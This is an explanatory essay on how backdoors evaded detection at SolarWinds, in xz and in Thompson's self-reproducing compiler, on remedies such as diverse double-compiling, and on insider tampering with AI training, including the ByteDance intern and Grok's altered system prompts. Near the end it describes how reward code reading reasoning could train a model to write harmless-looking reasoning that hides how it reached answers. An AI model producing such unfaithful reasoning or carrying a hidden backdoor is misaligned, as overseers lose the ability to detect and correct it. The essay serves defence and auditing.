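Krebs on Security (2020) reported that SolarWinds had told investors that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a backdoored version. Some news reports then treated 18,000 as the number of organisations the attackers had hacked. In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the real number was below 100.

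Part of the difference arose because some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. For the remaining customers, SolarWinds relied on a sample of DNS data, the records of which internet names computers look up. The sample suggested that only a very small proportion of the connected servers had interacted with the attackers' own server.

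The SEC, SolarWinds' opponent in court, also put the number of organisations that the attackers exploited further at approximately 100, so the figure doesn't rest only on the word of SolarWinds, which had an obvious interest in a low number. Federal Times' *SEC sues SolarWinds for alleged cyber neglect ahead of Russian hack* (2023) counts at least nine US government agencies among the victims, as well as prominent software and telecommunications providers.

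This restraint probably helped the backdoor go undetected for longer. If the attackers had used it on every network they could reach, thousands of administrators would have had a chance to notice. The attackers partly avoided the usual trade-off between damage and detection by distributing the backdoor widely and deciding later where to use it.

### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, was one of the roughly 100. Its staff logged in with a password and a code sent to their phones. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that in late November 2020 an alert showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone to receive these codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, and this one was first rated "severity zero", according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. FireEye's security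 staff asked the employee about it anyway. He had not registered a new phone, so somebody else was logging in as him.

Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports Mandia's testimony that the intruders had by then been in the network for "several months". FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. On 8 December it announced that an attacker, probably working for a state, had broken in and accessed the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' security. FireEye still didn't know how the attacker had first entered.

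The investigators followed nearly every lead they had and traced the earliest evidence of compromise to a SolarWinds server, as The Record reports from Mandia's testimony. They then decompiled the entire SolarWinds platform, turning the binary back into something close to source code, and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published instructions for detecting it the next day. It also found a kill switch in SUNBURST, a feature that made the backdoor stop running, and activated it with the help of Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers domain names. The kill switch did not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered.

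Decompiling works well on software like Orion. CrowdStrike prints part of the attackers' source code next to what a decompiler recovers from a backdoored binary, and the two are almost the same. So once FireEye suspected the product, a skilled analyst could read its decompiled code. Investigators who traced strange behaviour to an AI model would have no equivalent way to read the model.

### The warnings of May and October

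FireEye was not the first customer to notice something. In late May 2020 the US Department of Justice saw unusual traffic from a server on which it was trying out Orion, according to reporting by *Wired* that Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes. The department called in Microsoft and also Mandiant, which belonged to FireEye, so the company that exposed the backdoor in December had worked on an earlier sign of it. In June the department asked SolarWinds to investigate. (The SEC's complaint calls this customer "U.S. Government Agency A", but quotes testimony in which Brown refers to it as "DOJ".)

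SolarWinds came very close to finding the backdoor. It discovered that a part of Orion called the BusinessLayer was contacting an outside website and trying to send it information about the network. CrowdStrike's analysis shows that InventoryManager.cs, the file that SUNSPOT replaced, belongs to the BusinessLayer. Decompiling the BusinessLayer on the department's server and comparing it with the source code would very probably have revealed the backdoor six months earlier.

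Instead, the company seems to have looked for a weakness in genuine software. Brown thought that either the attacker was already on the department's system or someone was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. One employee worried that "we have exploit somewhere". The investigation found numerous vulnerabilities, some of them years old, and employees complained that they had too few people to fix them all. SolarWinds never found the cause of the traffic and scored the incident 0 on a scale from 0 to 3.

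In October 2020 a customer, a security company the SEC calls "Cybersecurity Firm B", reported that the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. Several SolarWinds employees saw that this resembled the earlier case. According to the SEC, the customer asked on a 5 November call whether SolarWinds had seen such behaviour before. One of these employees said it had not, and messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds' staff blamed a patch that the customer had failed to install. The customer replied that this looked like an unknown vulnerability and urged SolarWinds to treat it as the work of an external attacker. SolarWinds scored this incident 0 too, because it treated the problem as limited to one customer.

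SolarWinds' own, much shorter account from January 2021 confirms that the company investigated two customer incidents that may have been related to SUNBURST and missed the backdoor both times. Lying to one customer cannot fully explain these failures, since nobody had lied about the first incident when that investigation failed. A supplier rarely needs to decompile its own product because it has the source code, and here the source code was clean. The backdoor also imitated SolarWinds' normal network traffic. By October, the attackers had removed their code from the build environment, so a fresh build would probably have behaved normally.

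Each customer could see only its own server, but SolarWinds had both reports. Under the company's rules, a security compromise affecting several customers could score 2 or higher, which would have required staff to notify the chief executive. SolarWinds scored the two incidents separately, so neither reached that level. Complaints about a model may also reach its developer separately, and the developer can easily attribute each one to imperfect training.

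### Building the product three times

In May 2021 SolarWinds announced that it was building its software in three separate environments, with separate user credentials and changing build systems, and checking the integrity of the builds across them. An attacker repeating the SUNSPOT attack would now have to make the same change in all three.

Comparing builds from several environments works only if the environments are really separate. The SEC alleges that the intruders used several administrator accounts and moved freely between SolarWinds' corporate and development networks. Intruders with that access would have had little trouble compromising three build servers that shared an administrator. Untampered builds may also differ in details such as the recorded time unless they are reproducible, and SolarWinds does not specify whether its builds match bit for bit.

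If an attacker alters the repository, however, all three environments fetch the same malicious source code and produce matching results. The match would be as misleading as one from rebuilding xz from its compromised release archive. Parallel builds can show that the binary came from the source code, but someone still has to read the source code. SolarWinds believes the attackers copied files containing Orion's source code, so they could probably read it. It is less clear whether they could also have changed the repository. If they could, they presumably avoided it because, like Jia Tan, they feared someone might read the change.

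Customers cannot repeat SolarWinds' comparison because Orion's source code is private. They have to trust the company to run the comparison honestly and act on any mismatch. Customers of an AI developer with a private training pipeline would have to trust the developer in the same way.

The three environments also need a compiler. If they all use the same one and someone has tampered with it, the three binaries will match and all contain the same backdoor.

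## The compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Even if a developer reads a compiler's source code and finds it clean, a fresh copy compiled from that code may contain a backdoor, because the compiler used to build it may have been tampered with. In 1975 Ken Thompson built a C compiler for Unix that exploited this. It put a backdoor into the program that checks passwords at login. When someone used it to compile the compiler's own clean source code, it put the whole attack into the new copy.

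The idea came from Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 Air Force review of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. They noticed that the compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in the compiler could "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). They thought such a trap door would be harder to write than others but quite practical. Thompson had read the review but could no longer find it when he described his own version, so he credited an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for the reference.

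### Thompson's three stages

Thompson explained the attack in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), is three pages long and builds the argument in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. It does this by using one stored text twice, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. An English instruction works the same way: Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks." Anyone who follows it will write out both sentences again, including the quotation marks. Thompson's C program stores a list of its own characters, which it prints once as a list and once as ordinary text. Such a program can also contain any amount of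 extra material, which it copies along with itself.

In the second stage, a compiler keeps information that its source code no longer contains. C programmers write \v in text to mean a vertical tab, an invisible character with the code number 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, so the neatest way for its source code to handle \v is to define \v as \v. A compiler that doesn't yet support \v rejects that definition, so the programmer first writes the number 11, compiles the source, and installs the result as the new compiler. The programmer can then replace the number with \v, and the source will compile. From then on, each compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, though no source file contains it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. A developer who uses one AI model to train the next has a similar reason to wonder what the first model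 passes on.

The third stage combines the first two. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the login program and miscompiled it to accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have become suspicious, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions, using the self-printing trick to copy them. He compiled this version, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with that binary got another backdoored compiler.

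Thompson concluded that programmers can fully trust only code they wrote entirely themselves, and joked that a company that employed someone like him deserved extra suspicion. He was an insider because his colleagues depended on his group for their compiler.

### Ninety-nine lines

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, who also reconstructed the xz attack, saw the recording that September and asked Thompson for the code. He published it with notes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023). The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the list of characters the program needs to reproduce itself. The files are timestamped 19 June 1975.

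The backdoored compiler checks each line of source code it reads. When it reaches the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds instructions that also accept the password "codenih". It identifies its own source code by several distinctive lines appearing in order, because one of those lines is too common to identify the compiler alone. The compiler has an option to print the source text partway through processing. The backdoor does nothing when that option is on, because the printed text would show the additions.

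Thompson's compiler changes the source text only in its own memory, so recording a hash of every source file as the compiler reads it would not reveal the change. The same check would have exposed SUNSPOT's swap at SolarWinds.

Cox ran the code on a simulator of 1970s Unix. From the same clean source code, the clean compiler produced a binary of 10,724 bytes and the altered compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes, about a fifth larger. He installed the altered compiler, rebuilt it and the login program from clean source code, and logged in as the system's administrator with Thompson's password. At first he couldn't believe how short the code was. He had expected it to work deep inside the compiler, but it was a simple text substitution.

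### One byte larger each time

Thompson tried the compiler out on another group at Bell Labs. McIlroy (2021), in the Unix history mailing list exchange *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that someone in the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB) noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event* names a different group as the victim and states that the backdoor reached the login program within a month, but it relies on secondary sources. Cox compared many accounts and settled on PWB.

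Taking a ready-made binary was normal practice. John Mashey, who used one of the affected PWB systems, explained why in a November 1982 message that Plotnick (1983) reposted in *Need trojan horse info*. The language was changing so fast that an old compiler could rarely compile the newest compiler's source code, so PWB always had to fetch both the source and the binary.

In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Thompson (2021) recalls that PWB recompiled the compiler and it came out one byte larger, then recompiled it and it grew by another byte. They then "played with it until they broke the quine part", the self-reproducing code, and he is not sure they ever realised what was going on. The extra byte was his own mistake. Cox points out that Unix at the time rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the file must instead have grown by two bytes at every second attempt.

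Others remember PWB getting further. Mashey wrote that the tip-off was a name that appeared in the compiler's list of functions but not in the source code. In the same email exchange as Thompson, Linderman (2021) recalls that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the functions, possibly because of the extra byte. That would make sense, since unexplained growth is a good reason to look inside a binary. Mashey thought PWB found the backdoor only because Thompson had been "lazy" and made the extra code a separate function. He also doubted that anyone would have understood it if Thompson had not left his files lying around on the research machine.

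Mashey was writing about seven years after the events and Thompson about 46, and Mashey was in the group that received the backdoor. PWB therefore probably did learn what it had found, though perhaps only from Thompson's files. No source records exactly how long discovery took. The closest evidence is a 1982 message, also in Plotnick's repost, from Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's closest collaborator on Unix. Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted "several months", until someone copied a clean binary from another system. That is the time until removal, not discovery, and Ritchie's account of how the backdoor ended differs from Thompson's.

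Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained such a backdoor. He admitted to "considerable temptation", because the US National Security Agency was first acquiring Unix around that time.

Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody ever detected the attack. He has since corrected this on his web page, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, although he still sees no evidence that PWB recognised it as an attack. He warns against expecting the next attacker to make Thompson's mistake, since an attacker can check that the compiler reproduces itself byte for byte. The code Cox published already lacks the bug.

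### Compiling the compiler twice

Cox could see that 12,918 bytes was too many because he also had the clean compiler. An auditor with only the suspect compiler and its source code has no clean compiler for comparison, and recompiling the source with the suspect compiler gives 12,918 bytes again. Many compiler projects use this kind of recompilation test to catch errors, but a well-made version of Thompson's compiler passes it.

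A second compiler from another supplier could provide a comparison, but two honest compilers normally produce different binaries from the same source code. Deciding whether two different binaries do the same thing is extremely difficult. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences describing a way round this. David A. Wheeler, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, worked it out in detail, named it diverse double-compiling, and presented it in 2005 in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. With Thompson's compiler as the suspect, it would go like this:

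1. Compile the clean source code with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect, and here it is, at 12,918 bytes. This shows only that the build repeats exactly.
2. Compile the same source code with a second, independent compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler. Its size doesn't matter, because the second compiler has its own way of translating.
3. Compile the source code once more, this time with the intermediate compiler. The result is 10,724 bytes.
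4. Compare that result with the suspect. The sizes differ, so the suspect contains something that its source code does not account for. If the suspect had been clean, both files would have had 10,724 bytes, and every byte would have matched.

Cox did not run this test on Thompson's compiler. The 10,724 bytes in the third step are what the method predicts, given his measurements.

The prediction depends on the difference between a program's binary and its output. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will almost certainly produce different binaries from it, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, it and the intermediate compiler are different translations of the same source code, so given the same input they must produce the same output. The suspect wasn't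 used to build the intermediate compiler, so it couldn't have inserted a backdoor there.

The 2005 paper covered compilers that compile themselves. The 2009 dissertation extends the method to compilers built by a different "parent" compiler, and formally proves that the method works if its assumptions hold. Wheeler also tried it on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor of Thompson's type, which the test caught. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean sabotage. In a trial on a small C compiler, the test found an ordinary defect in how the compiler handled certain 8-bit numbers.

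### What a match depends on

The second compiler has to be independent of the first. Wheeler calls it "trusted", by which he means only that the auditor has good grounds to believe it contains nothing that would affect this one test. It may be slow, lack most features and even contain backdoors aimed at other programs. To pass the test, an attacker must corrupt both compilers so that they produce the same tampered result. This is hard because the auditor chooses the second compiler, possibly years after the attack, and can write one privately for the purpose.

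The trusted compiler works better as a check on another compiler than as a replacement for it. A compiler simple enough to trust may be too slow or limited for daily work. And if everyone switched to it, an attacker would have to corrupt only that one compiler, instead of both it and the compiler it checks.

The method also requires the suspect's source code to describe a deterministic compiler, one that produces the same binary whenever it gets the same input. Cox's first two altered compilers, for example, differed by a few bytes because each contained the name of its source file, and he had named the files differently. Wheeler found that organisations often could not regenerate their own compilers because they had not recorded everything that went into the build. The second compiler needn't be deterministic, but it must be able to compile the suspect's source code, including any non-standard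 language features it uses.

Most importantly, the source code must not contain a backdoor. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source code, so if the source code contains a backdoor, the intermediate compiler will reproduce it and the files will still match. If an older version built the compiler, someone must read that version's source code too, because an attacker could put a backdoor in one release and delete it from the source of the next. An auditor using Wheeler's method therefore still has to review source code, though this is much easier than reviewing a binary. Code review can also fail, as it did when xz's other maintainer apparently missed Jia Tan's readable sabotage of the project's Landlock check.

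Thompson warned that he could have put the backdoor in any program that handles other programs, or in the processor's microcode. Wheeler can treat libraries as part of the compiler or of its source code, but he has no equally easy answer for hardware. Comparing two chips is harder than comparing two files bit by bit, and chip designers often have no legal right to know everything that is supposed to be on their own chips.

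### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another remedy is to stop relying on existing large compiler binaries. Developers who work on bootstrappable builds start from a program so small that a person can check every byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source code, use that tool to build the next, and continue until they have a full compiler. A backdoor like Thompson's needs an older binary to hide in, but every binary used in this chain is either small enough to check or newly built from source code the developers can read.

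Wheeler's website describes several such efforts. GNU Mes, which combines a small C compiler with an interpreter for the language Scheme, is used early in building the operating system GNU Guix. One Mes release helped halve the unreadable binary code that Guix starts from. A commenter in the online discussion *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* says that Guix now builds everything from a 357-byte seed plus libguile, a library for running Scheme. If the comment is right, the library is a sizeable exception. A compiler also needs an operating system to run on, so the builder-hex0 project builds a simple system kernel from a tiny seed, then uses that kernel to build a C compiler. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau presented a C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix command shell instead.

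The two remedies work well together because diverse double-compiling can check the binaries that a bootstrap still relies on. The developers of GNU Mes did this on three Linux distributions, with three major versions of GCC, and later with a different compiler. They got a bit-for-bit identical Mes every time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of his method by anyone else. He adds that it raised confidence only somewhat, since three of the tests used versions of the same compiler and the distributions shared many components.

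Google's programming language Go avoids the problem in a third way. The Go compiler is written in Go, but its developers always build it with an earlier release instead of requiring it to compile itself. This chain of releases goes back to version 1.4, whose compiler was still written in C. Cox, who worked on Go, argues that a backdoor therefore can't stay hidden in the binary alone, because anyone can rebuild the whole chain starting from version 1.4. They still need a C compiler for the first step, but they can choose which one.

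### Do attackers bother?

Cox thinks "no one needs Ken's backdoor" because there are far easier attacks. Most people run binaries whose source code they can't get. Even for open-source software, hardly anyone checks that the binaries match the source, and programmers routinely download and run code written by strangers. The xz and SolarWinds attacks support his view, since neither required altering a compiler.

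Wheeler accepts that easier attacks exist, but points out that each can be detected by known methods. A reader can find a backdoor in source code, and rebuilding from source can reveal a swapped binary. Before diverse double-compiling, a backdoor like Thompson's survived both checks, could persist indefinitely, and might give the attacker control of every system built with the compiler. A government might think that worth years of work. A single person who knows compilers and has access to the right binary could also carry out the attack, and many insiders already have that access.

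But the attack is fragile, because Thompson's code looks for exact lines in two programs. If a colleague had rewritten the password line in the login program for an unrelated reason, the next build of that program would not have contained the backdoor. A similar change to the compiler's source code would have ended the attack the next time someone recompiled it. Wheeler replies that an attacker can look for many different lines, and that programmers who encounter a malfunctioning backdoor may take it for a compiler bug and work around it. But looking for more lines makes the compiler larger and gives a careful colleague more to notice.

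Attackers have tampered with build tools in practice, though mostly in simpler ways. In 2009 researchers found Induc, a virus that altered installed copies of the compiler for the language Delphi so that every program they then compiled carried the virus. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers of iPhone apps to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The copy inserted malicious code into the apps it built, which reached Apple's official store under their developers' names. The security company FireEye estimated that this attack, known as XcodeGhost, affected more than 4,000 apps. The affected apps included the messaging service WeChat and the game Angry Birds 2.

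Like Thompson's compiler, both attacks put malicious code into programs whose source code was clean. But Thompson designed his backdoor to survive a rebuild of the compiler from clean source code, and to affect only one other program. Induc spread as an ordinary virus and infected whatever its host compiled, which gave many more people a chance to notice it. XcodeGhost depended on developers using a counterfeit copy of Xcode, so a developer could have removed the malicious code by installing Apple's version and rebuilding the app. If the build was reproducible, an auditor could have exposed XcodeGhost by building the app with a genuine copy of Xcode and comparing the results, without needing diverse double-compiling.

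Wheeler knows of one reported attack that followed Thompson's design more closely. A programmer named Mike Stute, answering an online question about coders' worst nightmares, described a program that kept inserting subliminal messages however often he cleaned its source code. After 15 days he traced the problem to the compiler. Recompiling the compiler did not help, because a former graduate student had altered it to reinfect itself. The compiler also inserted a secret password into the login program. Wheeler cites only Stute's own account as evidence.

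## How long tampering went unnoticed, and what exposed it

No check designed to verify the software exposed any of these three backdoors. People found all three through side effects.

| | xz Utils | SolarWinds Orion | Thompson's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 848 days | About 14 months | Unknown, probably short |
| Time in circulation | 33 days | About 9 months | "Several months" until removal; date of discovery unknown |
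| First symptom | Memory errors, 9 days after release | Unusual traffic from a trial server, 2 to 3 months after release | A larger binary after a rebuild |
| Who noticed the symptom | People working on Red Hat's distributions | US Department of Justice | Programmer's Workbench group |
| What led to the discovery | Slow logins | A phone that an employee had not registered | A function missing from the source code |
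| Who made the discovery | Andres Freund, a user | FireEye, a customer | Programmer's Workbench group, according to Mashey |
| Planned checks that had passed | The project's tests; packaging by Debian and Fedora | Code review, build log, signature | Rebuild from clean source code |

### One attack, several start dates

The xz backdoor put users at risk for the 33 days it was in circulation. Jia Tan's first patch came 881 days before Freund's private warning, so anyone vetting the project's contributors had more than two years to become suspicious. A reviewer looking for hostile code had much less time, since Collin dates the first commit that prepared the backdoor to January 2024, at most eight weeks before the release.

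Jia Tan had commit access to xz for at least 421 days before the backdoored release, and used it mostly for useful work that a reviewer would have been right to approve. It would therefore be unfair to say that tampering in xz went undetected for two years.

The fourteen months at SolarWinds were different because the intruders had no right to be in the company's systems. An alert administrator could have caught them on any day of their preparation.

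Thompson could install his compiler as soon as he had written it, because he didn't need a false identity or a break-in. An engineer who already works on a training cluster is in much the same position. An AI developer shouldn't take the xz case to mean it would have two years to notice a saboteur.

### Symptoms that people explained away

The xz backdoor was in circulation for nine days before anyone saw a symptom, and it took another 24 days for anyone to recognise that symptom as a sign of a backdoor. At SolarWinds, it took two to three months for anyone to see a symptom and more than six further months to recognise what it meant. In both cases, roughly three quarters of the backdoor's time in circulation came after the first symptom was seen.

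Unintentional bugs gave the xz backdoor some cover. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports crashes on Gentoo, a Linux distribution, on the day of the release. The backdoor probably did not cause them, since Gentoo does not modify its login server in the way the backdoor needed. The likely cause was a genuine bug in the new ifunc code, which Jia Tan fixed on 5 March. When Jia Tan offered a supposed fix for the memory errors three days later, it must have looked like another repair to buggy new code.

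SolarWinds' staff also looked for a weakness in genuine software, and the Programmer's Workbench group tinkered with their compiler until it stopped growing. It was reasonable to suspect a bug first, because bugs are far more common than backdoors. But as a result, a backdoor could remain in place for months after people noticed its symptoms.

The attackers were also well placed to follow the investigations, through the xz bug reports and, allegedly, SolarWinds' emails. Freund chose not to warn the xz project, which seems to have kept Jia Tan from learning of the discovery. On 28 March, the day Freund warned Debian, Jia Tan was still asking Ubuntu to adopt the backdoored version 5.6.1. For the same reason, someone who suspects tampering in a training run should probably report it outside the team that manages the run.

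### How long malicious packages usually last

Three cases are too few to establish a typical detection time. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covers 174 malicious packages that attackers uploaded to three public repositories of reusable code between November 2015 and November 2019. On average, a package was available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it. The median was 67 days, and a few packages that lasted much longer, up to 1,216 days, raised the average.

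By this measure, neither xz's 33 days, about half the median, nor SolarWinds' nine months, somewhat above the average, was remarkable. The preparation is harder to compare, because most of the attacks in the dataset needed hardly any. In 61% of cases, the attacker gave a package a name similar to a popular one and waited for someone to mistype the popular name.

A few attacks in the dataset are closer to xz. The package that lasted 1,216 days came from an attacker who had taken over an abandoned project. The alleged attacker in the event-stream case gained ownership of that package, which had about 1.5 million downloads a week, by asking its developer. The malicious code was encrypted with a key taken from the description of one target program, so it ran only in that program. About 41% of the packages in the dataset acted only after checking for some condition, which makes them harder to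 catch in a test environment.

The averages may be unreliable. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain only 174, many of them from archives and mirrors. Packages that stayed online longer were more likely to have been copied, so the sample may overstate the typical time online. Also, 157 of the 174 belonged to 21 groups that shared code or depended on one another, so the sample contains far fewer than 174 independent attacks.

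One of these groups also shows that an attacker can lose a well-hidden package by publishing a second one that loads it. In December 2018 someone published a package called jeilyfish, which downloaded a script for stealing login keys. Nobody reported it for almost a year. Then a second package appeared that contained no malicious code but loaded jeilyfish, and both were removed within thirteen days.

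More recent figures come largely from companies that sell security tools. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* (2023) describes an attack on PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for training AI models. In December 2022 an attacker got a malicious package into the set of packages PyTorch depends on. It stole login keys, and people downloaded it more than 3,000 times in the five days before anyone detected it. The same article describes sabotage by an insider in the strict sense. In January 2022 the developer of two popular packages sabotaged them to protest against large corporations that used free software without giving anything back. His change broke thousands of projects and took two days to detect.

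At the other extreme, Socket describes a malicious package for the Go programming language that went undetected for years because the attacker exploited how Go's download service stores copies. Socket advises users to analyse what they have installed as well as the source repository, which is also the lesson of xz's release archive.

The differences probably have more to do with what the code did than with how skilled the people looking were. Code that breaks thousands of projects attracts attention at once. This matters for the "cooldown", a common precaution in which a company waits before installing new releases. Datadog (2026) found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package within a day of its release. A two-week wait would have protected them from both of JFrog's examples, but they could still have installed the backdoored xz.

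### The backdoors nobody has found

All these figures describe tampering that somebody discovered. This creates survivorship bias, an error that arises when the cases available for study differ systematically from the missing ones.

Part of the problem is the dataset's cutoff date. Ohm and colleagues last updated it on 27 January 2020, so a package from November 2015 could have gone unnoticed for four years and still have been included, but one from November 2019 could be included only if someone reported it within about three months. Recent packages made up much of the dataset because the number of known malicious packages was rising.

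Suppose, as an extreme example, that attackers spend four years planting equal numbers of two kinds of backdoor. People find the careless kind after a month and the careful kind after six years. A survey at the end of the four years would include only careless backdoors, so the average detection time would appear to be one month, when the true average is about three years. Collecting more cases that year wouldn't correct the figure. Statisticians can adjust for late discoveries, but they have to assume something about the share of backdoors that nobody will ever find.

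The xz backdoor came to light because it slowed down logins, and The Intercept (2024) describes Freund's discovery as inadvertent. Thompson's compiler came to light because a bug made it grow. A backdoor without a noticeable symptom would be much less likely to appear in the record, so these cases are weak evidence that backdoors usually reveal themselves. There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because the three cases are famous partly for being so elaborate, and they probably took more preparation than most.

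The same caution applies to AI, where there seems to be no well-documented public case of an insider planting a backdoor in a deployed model. Perhaps nobody has done it, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence of that unless the checks are good. If attackers had planted five such backdoors, and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered by now, the chance that all five would still be hidden is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

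### The ByteDance intern

Insiders have interfered with AI training in other ways. The best-known case was in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and the people involved disagree about most of what happened.

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to a company statement reported in Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company said the episode had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models, and that online reports of tens of millions of dollars in losses on a cluster of more than 8,000 processors were exaggerated. The tampering took place in June and July, according to an internal memo reported in Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

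The Chinese news outlet Jiemian, as summarised by Wu (2024), reported that the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out its computing resources. He reportedly used a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to insert destructive code into the team's shared models. Training became unstable and results fell short of expectations, but the company's machine-learning team could not work out why.

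*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report that asked the AI research community to reconsider an award to the intern, gives a much graver account. It alleges that he sabotaged at least two projects over five months by altering colleagues' copies of PyTorch, changing how it loaded data and in which direction it adjusted the weights. He allegedly made these changes inside containers (self-contained software environments on the cluster) that the version-control system did not track. The report also claims that he altered finished weights, and that he attended colleagues' meetings about finding the fault and then adapted his code to their methods. These claims fit the symptoms that Jiemian described, but whoever wrote the report was campaigning against him, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

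IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* relays a milder account that the former intern gave Bloomberg in October 2026. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong. ByteDance had sued him for 8 million yuan. A court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages. The ruling does not settle what he did, since either shutting down a colleague's job or secretly rewriting PyTorch could breach a contract.

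The interference may therefore have been a single incident or continued for up to five months. His colleagues reportedly noticed that training was unstable, but none of these accounts explains how ByteDance traced the interference to him.

If Jiemian's report is right, the case suggests that backdoors would be hard to find. Specialists could not find the source of the trouble even though it was visible, as it has to be when someone wants to disrupt a project, and a person planting a backdoor would try to cause no trouble.

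A second case from China was cruder. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer at a Beijing technology company logged in to an old server cluster in September 2024. His department had told staff that it would lose access to the cluster after moving its data, but his account still worked. He used the highest administrator rights to run a command deleting another department's files, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed a problem after 17 hours and stopped the command. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material that department had collected over several years.

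The engineer said he thought the data were no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space for an outside acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on his employer's machines. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. He apparently wanted to steal computing power and did not care what he destroyed. Even so, 17 hours is a long time for a company not to notice its training data disappearing.

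### Changes to Grok's instructions

The company xAI has twice blamed an unauthorised change for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Both changes were made to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. Neither involved training, so the weights stayed the same and xAI could undo the changes by editing text.

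According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reprints, someone modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to direct it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one user had asked for a baseball player's statistics. The replies were public and continued for a few hours, and users needed no technical skill to see that something was wrong.

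The person who made the change had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A similar incident had happened in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks against unreviewed changes, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

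The short duration is weak evidence of how fast xAI, or anyone else, would catch a backdoor. The May change had practically no trigger, so a huge audience saw its effects almost immediately. An instruction that applied only to questions from one government's staff might have lasted far longer. It would still have been easier to find than the same behaviour in a model's weights, because a system prompt is short enough to read in full.

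### What an accident can show

Developers also change their models' behaviour by mistake. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok unexpectedly reactivated a set of outdated instructions. Grok's replies became so offensive that xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot after 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The symptom was again public, and xAI found the cause only afterwards, in code that fed into Grok. Someone checking the published system prompt for changes would presumably have missed it.

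Anthropic has reported a less visible kind of error, and this one did affect training. In reinforcement learning, a program often computes the reward for a model's answer. Some of Anthropic's reward code had access to reasoning text that it should not have had. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may want to keep that text from the reward program. If a model earns rewards for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that no longer reflects how it reached the answer.

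An error like this need not crash a run or spoil its results. The model still receives rewards and improves at its tasks. Users would have little reason to complain, so someone has to inspect the training code or its records to find the error.

Such accidents are useful evidence about a developer's checks. If an honest mistake can go unnoticed throughout a training run, an insider could make the same change on purpose with at least as good a chance of escaping notice. The insider would also have a ready excuse, because colleagues have seen the mistake happen by accident.

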